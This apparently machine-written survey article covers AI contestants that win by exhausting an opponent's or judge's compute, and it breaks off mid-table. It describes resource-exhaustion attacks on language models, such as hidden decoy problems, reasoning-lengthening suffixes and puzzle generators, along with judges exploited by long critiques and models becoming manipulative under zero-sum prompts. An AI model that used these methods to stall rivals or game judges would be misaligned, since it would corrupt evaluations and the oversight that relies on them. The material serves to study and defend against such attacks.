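# Winning by Degrading an Opponent's or Judge's Compute in Contests Between AI Systems

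## How an AI system can win by weakening the other side

AI systems compete in games, in debates and in tests that another AI system marks. A contestant normally wins by playing or arguing better. It can also use a degradation strategy, which wins by reducing the opponent's or judge's usable compute, memory, context or time so that it can't do its job properly. Attacks that tie up a machine have a long history in computer security, and researchers now study similar attacks on neural networks. A contest adds a motive for such attacks, because each side gains whatever the other loses.

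### The five-in-a-row tournament of 1997

An early example comes from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it in a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolving programs. For the final project, students wrote programs that played five-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, on a board without edges. Most programs searched through possible moves and replies, but one used neuroevolution, in which a computer generates many neural networks, tests them, and breeds new ones from those that score best.

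The entry built on SANE, a neuroevolution method that Miikkulainen's student David Moriarty had developed and that the laboratory had used for Othello. *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1995) describes an earlier Othello system in which each network had 64 outputs, one for each square on the board, and played the legal square with the highest value. Such a network could not choose a square that didn't exist. An infinite board has too many squares to give each one an output, so the tournament entry encoded its move as coordinates, using output units with an exponential activation function. The value of such a unit grows exponentially with its input, so a few units can cover both near and distant squares, but they can also easily produce enormous numbers. An input of 3 gives a value of about 20, and an input of 12 gives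 about 163,000.

In the 1995 Othello work, a network's fitness against a search program was the number of games it won out of ten, so a forfeit would count the same as a well-played victory. In five-in-a-row, networks that opened with a move very far from the centre won many games, so selection kept that opening.

They won because of how the other programs stored the board. Those programs enlarged their stored board whenever a stone landed outside it. When a stone was far enough away, they ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the data structures, but a plain rectangular grid would explain the result. A grid 163,000 squares on each side has more than 26 billion cells, and at one byte per cell it would need hundreds of times the memory of a desktop computer of the period. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares could have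 recorded the distant stone by adding its two coordinates.

A message's amplification factor is the work it causes the recipient divided by the work it takes the sender. Here the factor was very large because making a distant move took the network no more work than making a near one.

The story is an anecdote and includes no count of games or wins. Miikkulainen repeats it in a textbook chapter, *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, but he and Moriarty also helped write the 2018 collection, so the two versions are not independent. The mechanism is still simple enough to be credible, and the conditions for it are ordinary. One player's output became the other's input, the resources needed to handle that input depended on its content, and the rules gave the win to whichever program was still running.

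### Who sends what, and who pays

Those conditions recur, to different degrees, in the main settings where AI systems now compete. One is self-play, which trains an agent against itself or earlier versions of itself. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) reports that self-play has produced agents that surpass human players at chess, Go and StarCraft. A self-play league adds specialised rivals to the pool of opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. Its main agents played one another and the rest of the pool, league exploiters played the whole pool, and main exploiters played only the main agents, to expose their weaknesses.

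In a league, players send each other moves, and each works out its reply within its own limits on time and memory. How much a move can increase the opponent's work depends on the interface between them. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no intermediate rewards. As in the Austin tournament, how an agent won made no difference. But each agent always receives 512 numbers and chooses among 186 actions, whatever its opponent has done, so the game has no equivalent of the distant stone. By contrast, in Digital Red Queen, another self-play system, language models evolve small programs that compete to survive inside a single virtual machine and share its limited memory.

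Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge with less ability or time than they have. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents it as one of the main ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they would struggle to check alone. The word is also used more loosely for groups of models that discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two uses. Only the version with a judge is relevant here.

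A speech in a debate goes to both the judge and the other debater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. As Alice, the model writes a solution. As Bob, it reads that solution and writes a critique. A smaller, weaker Gemini model then reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice wins. This judge repeats the process eight times independently, and the votes set the rewards, so if six of the eight go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both players also reason before they write, but neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. Bob's private reasoning therefore adds no work for Alice or the judge, while the judge must process every word of his critique eight times. Those judgments use none of Bob's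 compute, although the researchers did penalise critiques that ran over a word limit.

In an evaluation, the contestants need not communicate with each other. They send their answers to an AI judge, a model that scores or compares other systems' outputs, and the organiser pays for the judging. AI judges also supply rewards in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses judges for both purposes. One judge scored eight responses to each query during the training of small models, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was used only to grade the finished models. An answer that takes a lot of compute to read or is hard to assess burdens the judge, but it harms a rival only if it changes the judge's verdict.

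### What a language model's work costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50. For both models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

Input and output tokens both cost money because both take computation. A model first processes the whole request, relating each token to the others. The computation this takes, if done in full, grows with the square of the text's length (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*). The model then writes its answer one token at a time, doing a new round of computation for each, until it produces a marker that ends the text. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory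 to avoid recomputing them, and these take up more space as the text gets longer.

The Othello networks of 1995 did about the same amount of arithmetic for every position. A language model's arithmetic depends on how much text it receives and how much it writes, and an opponent has some influence over both. The opponent controls the length of its own messages, and their content affects the length of the reply. Researchers have built inputs, called sponge examples, that make a network use as much energy or time as possible.

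The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 128,000 can be output. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that everything in a request takes up room, including instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool results, and the answer itself.

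The model also reprocesses the conversation history on every new turn. Suppose an opponent sends 1,000 tokens in each of twenty rounds. The recipient processes the first message twenty times, the second nineteen times, and so on, for a total of 210,000 tokens of incoming text, not counting its own replies. Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing the processed form of text the model has already read. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra. But cached text still occupies the context window, and the cost model in *SeekJudge* (2026), which treats repeated input as free, still counts every output token at full price.

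Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The customer doesn't see these tokens but pays for them at the output rate. On GPT-6 Astra, 500 reasoning tokens cost $0.025 and 50,000 cost $2.50, so an opponent that can pose a problem that takes more reasoning can raise the bill a hundredfold without sending more text.

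Prices can also jump at a threshold. Once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by 50% for the whole request. Reading 272,000 uncached tokens costs $2.72, and reading 273,000 costs $5.46. If an exchange is already near that limit, two or three extra pages from the other side could double the price of reading everything before them.

Nearly all of the cost of running an AI judge can come from the text it reads. When contestants write most of that text, they largely determine what the judging costs. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), three Qwen models returned 211,386 judgments for about $288. They read roughly 1.6 billion tokens and wrote 12.4 million, or about 7,550 input tokens and 59 output tokens per judgment. At the listed rates, input accounts for about 96% of the cost.

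The remaining resource is time. Latency is the time between a request to a system and its response. Like the bill, it rises when the system has more to read, and especially when it has more to write. Paying more can offset some of the delay. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs at up to two and a half times the usual speed for double the price.

### Missing answers, worse answers and late answers

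Making an opponent work harder helps only if the extra work changes the outcome. The most direct way is to keep the opponent from answering at all, as when the Austin programs crashed. Language models can also fail to answer without crashing. Anthropic's interface returns an error if the input alone exceeds the context window, and OpenAI warns that a model can use up its whole token allowance on reasoning, so that the customer pays but receives no visible answer. How much a missing answer helps the attacker depends on the default outcome, which is the result the rules assign when a player or judge crashes, times out or gives no valid answer. In Austin, a program that crashed lost.

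The victim may instead answer on time but less well, which is harder to notice because nothing breaks. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, which happens even before the context window is full. A judge can be affected similarly. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that weaker judges may pass excessively long wrong answers as correct, and that a model in training can then learn to exploit the error. The paper does not measure this effect.

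Gu and colleagues stress that an attack on latency may delay the victim's answer without changing it, so a monitor that checks only whether predictions are correct may fail to detect the attack. They also argue that a large amplification factor does not guarantee a failure, since much depends on the system around the model. If an attacker makes a component ten times slower, and that component normally accounts for a tenth of the total response time, the whole response takes 1.9 times as long and still meets a deadline set at twice the normal time. If the component normally accounts for half the response time, the same slowdown makes the response take 5.5 times as long and miss the deadline.

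Avoiding one of these effects can cause another. An organiser who caps a model's output to prevent late answers will sometimes get a truncated answer, or none. A player that cuts its reasoning short to finish in time may give a worse answer.

### With and without intent

Most of the research that Gu and colleagues survey assumes an attacker who chooses an input for its effect on the victim. The Austin story can be explained without one. The network received the board and produced a move, with no information about its opponents' memory, and its designer had chosen the exponential units to cover a wide board. Distant opening moves led to wins, so selection favored networks that made them.

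Lehman and colleagues report a similar case outside any contest. Researchers who used evolution to repair faulty programs limited each candidate's processor time to stop runaway computation. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit.

Reinforcement learning can do the same with language models. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew much longer and that he won on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text, and they think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. This is only a partial case of a degradation strategy, because the win rate alone can't show whether the longer critiques overloaded the judge or the judge mistook length for quality.

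The tricks an agent learns depend on the opponents it trains against. The distant move worked in Austin because other students' programs had a particular weakness. Ananda Kumar's results show that the pool of training opponents can strongly shape what an agent learns, even in a game without such a weakness. The recipe that kept fixed outside opponents in training produced the agents that were hardest to beat for every outsider tested, but those agents finished on average 17.7th of 20 against other trained agents. A league that includes a rival prone to crashing would presumably reward whatever makes that rival crash.

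A ban on deliberate sabotage may deter a person, but it doesn't stop a habit that selection has produced, because selection responds only to the score. In the program-repair cases, researchers had to change the fitness function or forbid the behaviour outright. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques, which kept the debate balanced but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

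## When the scoring rules reward an opponent's failure

Weakening a rival takes effort, so a player gains from it only if the effort pays for itself. Let V be the value of a win over a loss, Δp the increase in the sender's chance of winning, and c the sender's cost. A degradation strategy pays when

Δp × V > c

A contest's rules affect all three quantities. The prize sets V, and the default outcome largely determines Δp. If the rules score only wins, a player loses nothing by using compute within its own limit, so c can be close to zero.

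### The cost of exhausting a rival

Call the amplification factor A. A victim with B units of work left to spend runs out once the sender has spent B/A.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a victim can spend 100,000 tokens on a game and A is 50. The sender then needs 2,000 tokens to exhaust the victim, which costs 10 cents at $50 per million tokens. If a win is worth $10 and exhausting the victim raises the sender's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the expected gain is $2, or twenty times the cost. If A were 1, the sender would need 100,000 tokens, costing $5, for the same $2 gain. The sender breaks even when A is 2.5. In general, if each unit of work costs the sender k, the strategy pays when A is greater than kB/(Δp × V). The attack is therefore easier to justify when the prize is bigger or the victim's budget is smaller.

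Besides costing money, an attack uses up budget that the sender could have used for its own play. If two players have equal budgets and A is 1, both run out at the same moment.

Who benefits from an opponent's failure depends on how the rules score it. Suppose an attack makes the rival fail in a fraction f of games, and the sender would otherwise score p on average, with a draw counting as half a win. If a failure counts as a loss, the sender's average score rises by f × (1 − p), so every player gains, and weak players gain most. If it counts as a draw, the change is f × (0.5 − p), which is zero between equals and positive only for the weaker side. If the organiser discards the game, the average stays at p.

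### What a league's ratings record

Leagues often rank players by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players. If one player scores s against another, the implied difference is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A player that is exactly as good as its opponents but makes them forfeit 10% of their games wins those games and half of the rest. It scores 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the formula gives it a lead of about 35 points. With forfeits in 20% of games the lead would be about 70 points, and with forfeits in half of them about 190.

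A player that learned to win 55% of its games by better play would gain the same 35 points, but the two players' results would differ against new opponents. If only half of the pool had the weakness, the player exploiting it would score 0.525 overall and its lead would shrink to about 17 points. Against opponents without the weakness, it would have no lead. An organiser who recorded how each game ended could also tell the two players apart, since the one exploiting the weakness still scores only 0.50 in the games that both sides finish.

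Reinforcement learning usually keeps no record of how an agent won. It makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in Ananda Kumar's card game, a score of 0.55 gives an average reward of 0.10 whether the extra wins came from good moves or from an opponent's crashes. Training uses only the reward, so which of the two an agent learns will depend on which it finds first and which is easier to improve.

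When the opponent is a copy of the learner, the learner's average score is 0.50 by symmetry, however good it is at causing forfeits. What it learns should depend on whether it can avoid forfeiting by changing its own behaviour. If a player forfeits because it reasons for too long, each forfeit penalises long reasoning, and the learner may become harder to exhaust as it gets better at exhausting others. If a player forfeits because of the software around it, such as a fixed memory limit, it can protect itself only by crashing the other side first, so training rewards attacking quickly.

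Frozen past versions can't adapt in either case, so an attack that works on them keeps earning reward for as long as they stay in the pool. The weakness can also be in a third party. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' debates was biased towards longer text, and Alice could do nothing about it.

### The program tournament of 2013

In 2013, a member of the online forum LessWrong who posted as AlexMennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament that tested what happens when an organiser tries to stop players from benefiting when an opponent fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

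The players were computer programs, and each received the other's source code before choosing. Researchers call the study of such games program equilibrium. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Oesterheld explains that a program may check whether the other program looks cooperative, or check something pointless, such as whether the other program's fifth character is an "a".

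Each of the 21 entries played one round against each of the others. A program had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Anything else, including a crash or a failure to stop, counted as "Other". The winner would receive half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. In the payoffs below, the first number in each cell goes to the program named in the row.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects | Rival gives "Other" |
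|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **"Other"** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that failed to answer received what it would have earned by cooperating, and its rival received what it would have earned if the program had defected. AlexMennen chose these payoffs so that a program would never benefit from failing to answer or from making its rival fail. They achieve this in terms of the program's own points, because failing always earns one point less than defecting, and making a rival fail earns the same as having it defect and less than having it cooperate.

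Before the deadline, one participant pointed out that a defector could still gain on a rival by making it fail to answer. When both programs defect, each gets 1 point. If one defects and the other fails to answer, the defector still gets 1 but its rival gets 0. AlexMennen agreed but expected little trouble. He argued that with many entries, taking one point from one rival would matter little. He also thought a rival that studied its opponent closely enough to fall into such a trap was probably looking for a chance to cooperate, which would be worth more. The participant replied that the points would add up if every clever program set the same trap whenever mutual defection was otherwise certain.

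The time limit was also hard to enforce. In an early trial of AlexMennen's timer, a program in an endless loop ran for about 18 seconds before it stopped.

### A program that slept for nine seconds

Many entries ran their rival's code to see what it would do instead of analysing it, and the running time counted against their own ten seconds. This was risky even without sabotage. Participants discussed "MimicBots", which simulate the opponent's response to them and then copy it. Two simple MimicBots would simulate each other simulating each other until both ran out of time. One proposed fix was to cooperate outright with a small probability ε and simulate otherwise, which gives an expected depth of 1/ε simulations against a copy of itself. If ε is 0.1, the expected depth is ten simulations, all counted against the same time limit.

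A participant named Quinn used this dependence deliberately. In the comments on AlexMennen's *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013), another participant worked out that Quinn's entry cooperated with programs that always cooperated, and against everything else waited nine seconds before defecting, which kept it within the ten-second limit. A rival that ran it once had one second left, but a rival that ran it twice needed 18 seconds, an amplification factor of 2 in clock time. Any delay above five seconds would have put the second rival over the limit.

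Quinn confirmed that this was the purpose. A rival that tested the program twice would learn that it defected and would defect in return, so Quinn expected only one point from that game anyway and saw no reason to let the rival score one too.

The official result was weak evidence of whether this worked, because each pair met once and chance played a large part. The top three entries ignored their rivals' code and chose at random. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times, and Quinn's entry had the highest average.

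| Entry | What it did | Official score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the official run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50–50 | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50–50 | 38 | 32.03 |
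| HonoreDB | Simulated its rival twice, then imitated it | 23 | 26.43 |
| Three identical entries | Always cooperated | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.12, 26.06 and 26.10 |

The three identical entries finished up to four points apart in the official run but within 0.06 of each other in the reruns, so the averages are much more reliable.

Quinn's first-place score of 37.08 points must have come almost entirely from choosing when to defect, not from the nine-second wait. A defector earns one point when a rival runs out of time, the same as when the rival defects. The wait could have raised Quinn's score only if it led some rival to cooperate, for instance one with a timer that made it cooperate when time ran short, and nobody reported such a case.

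The comparison with selbram's entry, which defected without stalling and averaged only 0.93 points less, supports this. Quinn's program also gave up a point in each of its three games against unconditional cooperators, taking 2 where a defector would take 3. If selbram's program played the reruns as it had played the official run, Quinn's earned almost four points more than selbram's in the other games. Quinn explained that cooperating with the cooperators was bait. Some entries tested a rival by running it against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated with any rival that passed, so Quinn's program passed the test and then defected against them.

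The wait did affect at least one rival. HonoreDB's entry ran out of time against Quinn's, and HonoreDB admitted to having had no time to add "some of the obvious safeguards". Quinn later wondered whether even causing this timeout had been a mistake, because the same entry had cooperated with selbram's. If it had also cooperated with Quinn's, Quinn would have received 3 points instead of 1, and HonoreDB would still have received 0. But another participant checked the code and found that HonoreDB's program did not cooperate with a plain defector, so it was unlikely to have cooperated with Quinn's. The wait therefore probably took one point from HonoreDB without lowering Quinn's score. In the reruns, an extra point would have moved HonoreDB's entry from 15th place to 13th.

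Quinn's program could not exploit most of its opponents. The random entries never ran anyone's code. The four largest programs used threads, which let a program run a simulation and a timer at the same time, and several entries used such timers to stop a slow simulation and defect. Against those entries, Quinn's program got the ordinary result of mutual defection. selbram's entry also returned its defection in time. This mattered because a single point per run from selbram would have exceeded the gap between first and second place.

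A more selective version might have done more damage. One participant considered a program that would loop forever if its opponent's code was very short, reasoning that such an opponent was probably a test case inside another program's simulation. The program would rarely have looped in its real games.

### Own points and lead over rivals

Absolute scoring rewards a player only for the points it earns, while relative scoring rewards its lead over the others, as happens when only first place wins a prize. With the 2013 payoffs, stalling gained a player nothing under absolute scoring but still gave it an advantage under relative scoring.

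How much a player gains from an opponent's failure depends on the number of players. In a contest between two, taking a point from the rival adds a full point to the lead. Among 21 entries, it adds a point to the lead over that rival but only 0.05 to the lead over the average of the other 20. AlexMennen's reply that the effect would be small rests on this arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to a two-player game, where whatever one side loses goes to the other.

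Relative scoring affects cooperation as well as stalling. Suppose four programs play under the 2013 payoffs and all defect, so that each earns 3 points. One of them then begins to cooperate with everyone. Two of the others cooperate with it in return but still defect against the rest, and the last one defects against everybody. The cooperator now has 4 points and the defector has 5, so the cooperator has raised its score by a third but lost its tie for first place. One participant complained that the prize had turned a game in which everyone could do well into one with a single winner, and proposed rewarding each entry for its own score.

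Participants also suggested changing the payoffs and rules, for example by giving both programs −1 whenever either failed to stop. Stalling would then leave both programs two points worse off than mutual defection, so a program that stalled a rival would gain nothing on that rival and fall behind the rest of the field. But a shared penalty gives more power to a program whose author doesn't mind losing. Another commenter imagined an entry that timed out against everyone except the one competitor it was secretly helping. Under the 2013 payoffs this would hurt the others no more than defecting would, but under a shared penalty each of them would lose two more points. The tournament's limit of one entry per person made such a partnership harder to arrange, though two people could still have agreed on one.

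Another proposal was to count any answer except "C" as a defection. If a defector's rival timed out, both would then receive 1 point, so stalling the rival would neither raise the defector's score nor extend its lead. But a program would no longer have any reason to finish. It could run out the clock against a cooperator and still collect 3 points, so the organiser would have to run more games for the full ten seconds.

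The person who proposed the shared penalty also suggested banning timers and threads, which looks weaker. The ban would have stopped Quinn's method, but a program can also waste time with an endless loop, and without threads its rivals would have lost their main protection. When someone raised a similar ban before the deadline, a participant objected for that reason.

AlexMennen was disappointed with the results and doubtful about a second tournament without better rules. In 2014 another member, tetronian2, announced a successor with a smaller penalty for running out of time, so a rival had less to gain by stalling. Programs could still simulate each other but could no longer read each other's code. The game also lasted many rounds, so a program could learn about its rival from earlier moves. *Followup to*, tetronian2's post with the results, describes AnderBot, one of the eleven entries,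 which didn't use simulation. It began by cooperating and then copied its rival's previous move for ten turns. A rival can't make such a program run out of time by being slow to simulate.

### Language models told that only one can win

Quinn read the rules and saw what relative scoring made possible. Language models may also behave differently when they learn that only one of them can win. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the instructions to groups of models that discussed a question over several rounds. In the ordinary version, the models worked on the task. In the competitive version, each model read that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and "be removed from the platform". "Debate" here loosely means a group discussion, and all the models wrote their proposals at the same time.

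The researchers describe the change as a shift in what each model tries to maximise. A model's reward is a weighted sum of a task goal and a competition goal, and in an ordinary discussion the weight on competition is zero. This resembles the difference between absolute and relative scoring, but the experiment changed only the prompt and did not train any model on such a reward.

The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models in 2025. Another language model rated their answers for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated claims about their own work, and attacks on other participants. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. Under the competitive prompt, the score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on short persuasive essays and from 0.25 to 1.15 on open-ended research questions. It rose only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions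 with a definite answer, which the models had to find by searching documents.

The persuasive essays also became less factual, falling from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20. A statistical test detected drift from the topic in 80.7% of cases on the persuasion task, up from 14.7%, but on the research questions the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

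These results show that a few sentences about winning and elimination can make models more combative and less accurate. The experiment measured rhetoric and answer quality, but not how many tokens the models made each other read, how long they took, or whether any of them ran out of context, so it doesn't show that competition leads models to exhaust one another's compute. The prompt also combined a single-winner rule with a threat of removal, so the effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

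The models were less combative when another model acted as a fair judge and commented on the correctness, clarity and other qualities of each round's proposals. On the persuasion task, the over-competition score fell from 1.18 to 0.71, and factuality recovered from 0.26 to 0.36. On the search questions, however, accuracy halved from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments drew the models towards agreement and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

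## Inputs that make a model compute, write or think longer

The example of the exhausted rival in the previous section assumed an amplification factor of 50. Since 2020, researchers have measured actual amplification factors by building inputs that make a neural network do far more work than other inputs of the same size. They usually assume the victim is an online service or a battery-powered device, and none of the experiments below is a contest. The mechanisms also apply to contests, because a player has to process whatever its opponent sends.

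### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked the vision and language models of the time and raised their energy use by a factor of 10 to 200.

An input can make a model do more computation by defeating a hardware shortcut. In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so some accelerator chips save energy by skipping the multiplications that involve it. If an input produces few zeros, and so a high "activation density", the chip has to do nearly all of the multiplications.

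This kind of attack is limited because it can only make the chip do work it normally skips. If 60% of the values are normally zero and the chip skips all of them, it does 40% of the full work, so even a perfect sponge example can increase the work to at most 2.5 times the normal amount. Many systems don't have this saving to begin with. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary software for graphics processors generally doesn't skip scattered zeros.

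The other source was the number of tokens. Two texts with the same number of characters can contain very different numbers of tokens, since a common word is often a single token while a rare or misspelt one breaks into several. A confusing input can also lengthen the output, since a translation system that receives one may keep writing until it reaches its length limit.

These inputs affected language models most. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which reviews the earlier results, reports a roughly 30-fold increase in energy use for language models whose internals the attackers could inspect. A single input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

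Shumailov and colleagues searched for these inputs in two ways, one of which was a genetic search. It resembles the neuroevolution behind the five-in-a-row player of 1997, but it evolves inputs instead of networks and keeps those that make the victim use the most time or energy. The attacker only needs to measure that time or energy, so the search works on a closed system.

The gradient-based search needs full access to the network, as Müller and Quiring (2024) explain in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. It uses the network's derivatives to find an input x that maximises

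Σₗ ‖aₗ(x)‖₂

where aₗ(x) is the list of values that layer l outputs and the double bars measure the overall size of that list. The attacker really wants as many non-zero values as possible. But a count changes in whole steps and gives the search no slope to follow, so the size of the values stands in for it. Müller and Quiring also studied how uniform surfaces in an image affect activation density, and they derived simpler attacks that work about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

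Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training. An attacker who controls a few of the model's updates, for instance because its owner has outsourced the training, can make the model use more energy and time on every later input, almost cancelling the benefit of a hardware accelerator. Repairing the model may be too expensive for most users. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* extends sponge examples to spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses and use little energy while silent. It includes both attacks on individual inputs and a universal attack.

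### Keeping a language model from stopping

Making a rival use more energy rarely decides a match unless it also slows the rival down or costs it money. A language model's response time and running cost depend mainly on how much it writes.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the marker that ends the text. If that marker had a fixed 1 in 500 chance at each step, the average output would be 500 tokens, and at 1 in 5,000 it would be 5,000. The marker's actual probability varies from step to step, but an input that lowers it still makes the output longer. Reasoning models use a second marker to end their reasoning, and an attacker can try to delay that too.

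Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, did both. They added ten tokens to the end of a maths problem and used the victim's gradients to choose them, over 1,000 rounds of substitutions per problem. Part of what the search minimised was

(1/T) × Σₜ [P(end of reasoning at step t) + P(end of text at step t)]

where T is the number of tokens in the output. A second part made the model more likely to use words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A third pushed it towards a very long sample response, counting only the 1% of tokens that depended most on the prompt, because a model will produce words like "the" anyway.

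The tests used two small models from 2025 that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1. On 50 school maths problems, the Llama version normally used an average of 574 reasoning tokens. The long sample response alone raised this to 1,100, adding the delayed markers raised it to 1,447, and all three parts together raised it to 1,914.

The Qwen version's reasoning rose ninefold, from 169 tokens to 1,531. But its written answers became shorter, so its total output grew only 3.6 times, from 479 tokens to 1,724. When the model always chose the likeliest next token, its response time also grew 3.6 times, from 11.9 to 42.4 seconds. With random sampling, response time grew more, from 16 to 149 seconds.

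The attack also raised the victim models' accuracy on school maths problems, from 70% to 92% for the Llama version and from 82% to 88% for the Qwen version. In a match without a tight clock or budget, a player who used this attack might help its opponent.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result overthinking. The output is longer than necessary, but it stays on the subject and the model eventually stops. The paper distinguishes this from "unbounded drift", in which the model falls into a loop and no longer stops normally. Overthinking is likely to make an answer late, while a loop is more likely to leave it truncated or missing, so a loop's value to an opponent depends on the default outcome.

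### Decoys, broken problems and puzzles

An attacker can also give the model an extra problem to solve. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid one in text, such as a web page, that a model reads while answering a user's question. The model solves both problems but reports only the answer to the user's question, so the user sees nothing unusual. The hidden problem comes with a plausible reason to solve it and has only a trivial effect on the answer. Without such a reason, models tended to ignore the problem.

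Sudoku puzzles made better decoys than problems that are harder for people. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for a set of quantum problems. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a Sudoku has many small steps that a model can check, and each failed check makes it try again. For their main tests they used Markov decision processes, which are exercises in calculating the best choices over a series of steps and also have many small steps to check. A language model then wrote variants of the exercise, and the researchers kept those that used the most tokens.

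*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on robots through writing that their cameras can see. The writing reliably slowed the robots' models only when it seemed to call for more reasoning, not when it was arbitrary.

Another way to prolong reasoning is to pose a problem that lacks a condition needed to solve it. Reasoning models often keep looking for a solution. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 343 tokens on a set of school maths problems and 3,093 on versions with a condition missing.

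Wang and colleagues automated the damage. They split each problem into its premises and its final question. A genetic algorithm then swapped questions between problems and added, removed or exchanged premises. It scored each broken problem x by

f(x) = α × length + (1 − α) × hesitation

where "length" is the number of reasoning tokens and "hesitation" counts words that signal doubt or a change of mind. Both are measured relative to the other problems in the same generation. In a test on competition maths, scoring by length alone (α = 1) gave an average of 6,258 tokens, while α = 0.7 gave 18,315. They suggest that a search for length alone gets stuck on inputs that merely make the model wordy.

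Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write puzzles that make a victim model reason for longer. Testing the puzzles on the victim was slow, especially when they worked well. One test model took 23 seconds to answer a weak puzzle and 191 seconds to answer a strong one. They instead used a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the victim's internal state after it read the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were rough, with a correlation of about 0.56 on a model the network had not trained on, but they were good enough to rank puzzles. Training also needed a reward for variety, because without it the attacking model wrote nearly the same puzzle every time.

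In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that produce long replies, regardless of what the prompts mean. Their program converts a short list of numbers into a 20-token prompt, sends it to the victim model and records the length of the reply. It then adjusts the numbers towards those that gave the longest replies. The attacker never sees the victim's internals, but the prompts are hard for a person to read.

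### Comparing the five attacks

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Models tested | Increase | Was the answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive Reasoning Attack, Si and colleagues | The victim's weights and gradients | Two small DeepSeek-R1 derivatives (2025) | 3 to 9 times the reasoning tokens | Yes, and often more accurate |
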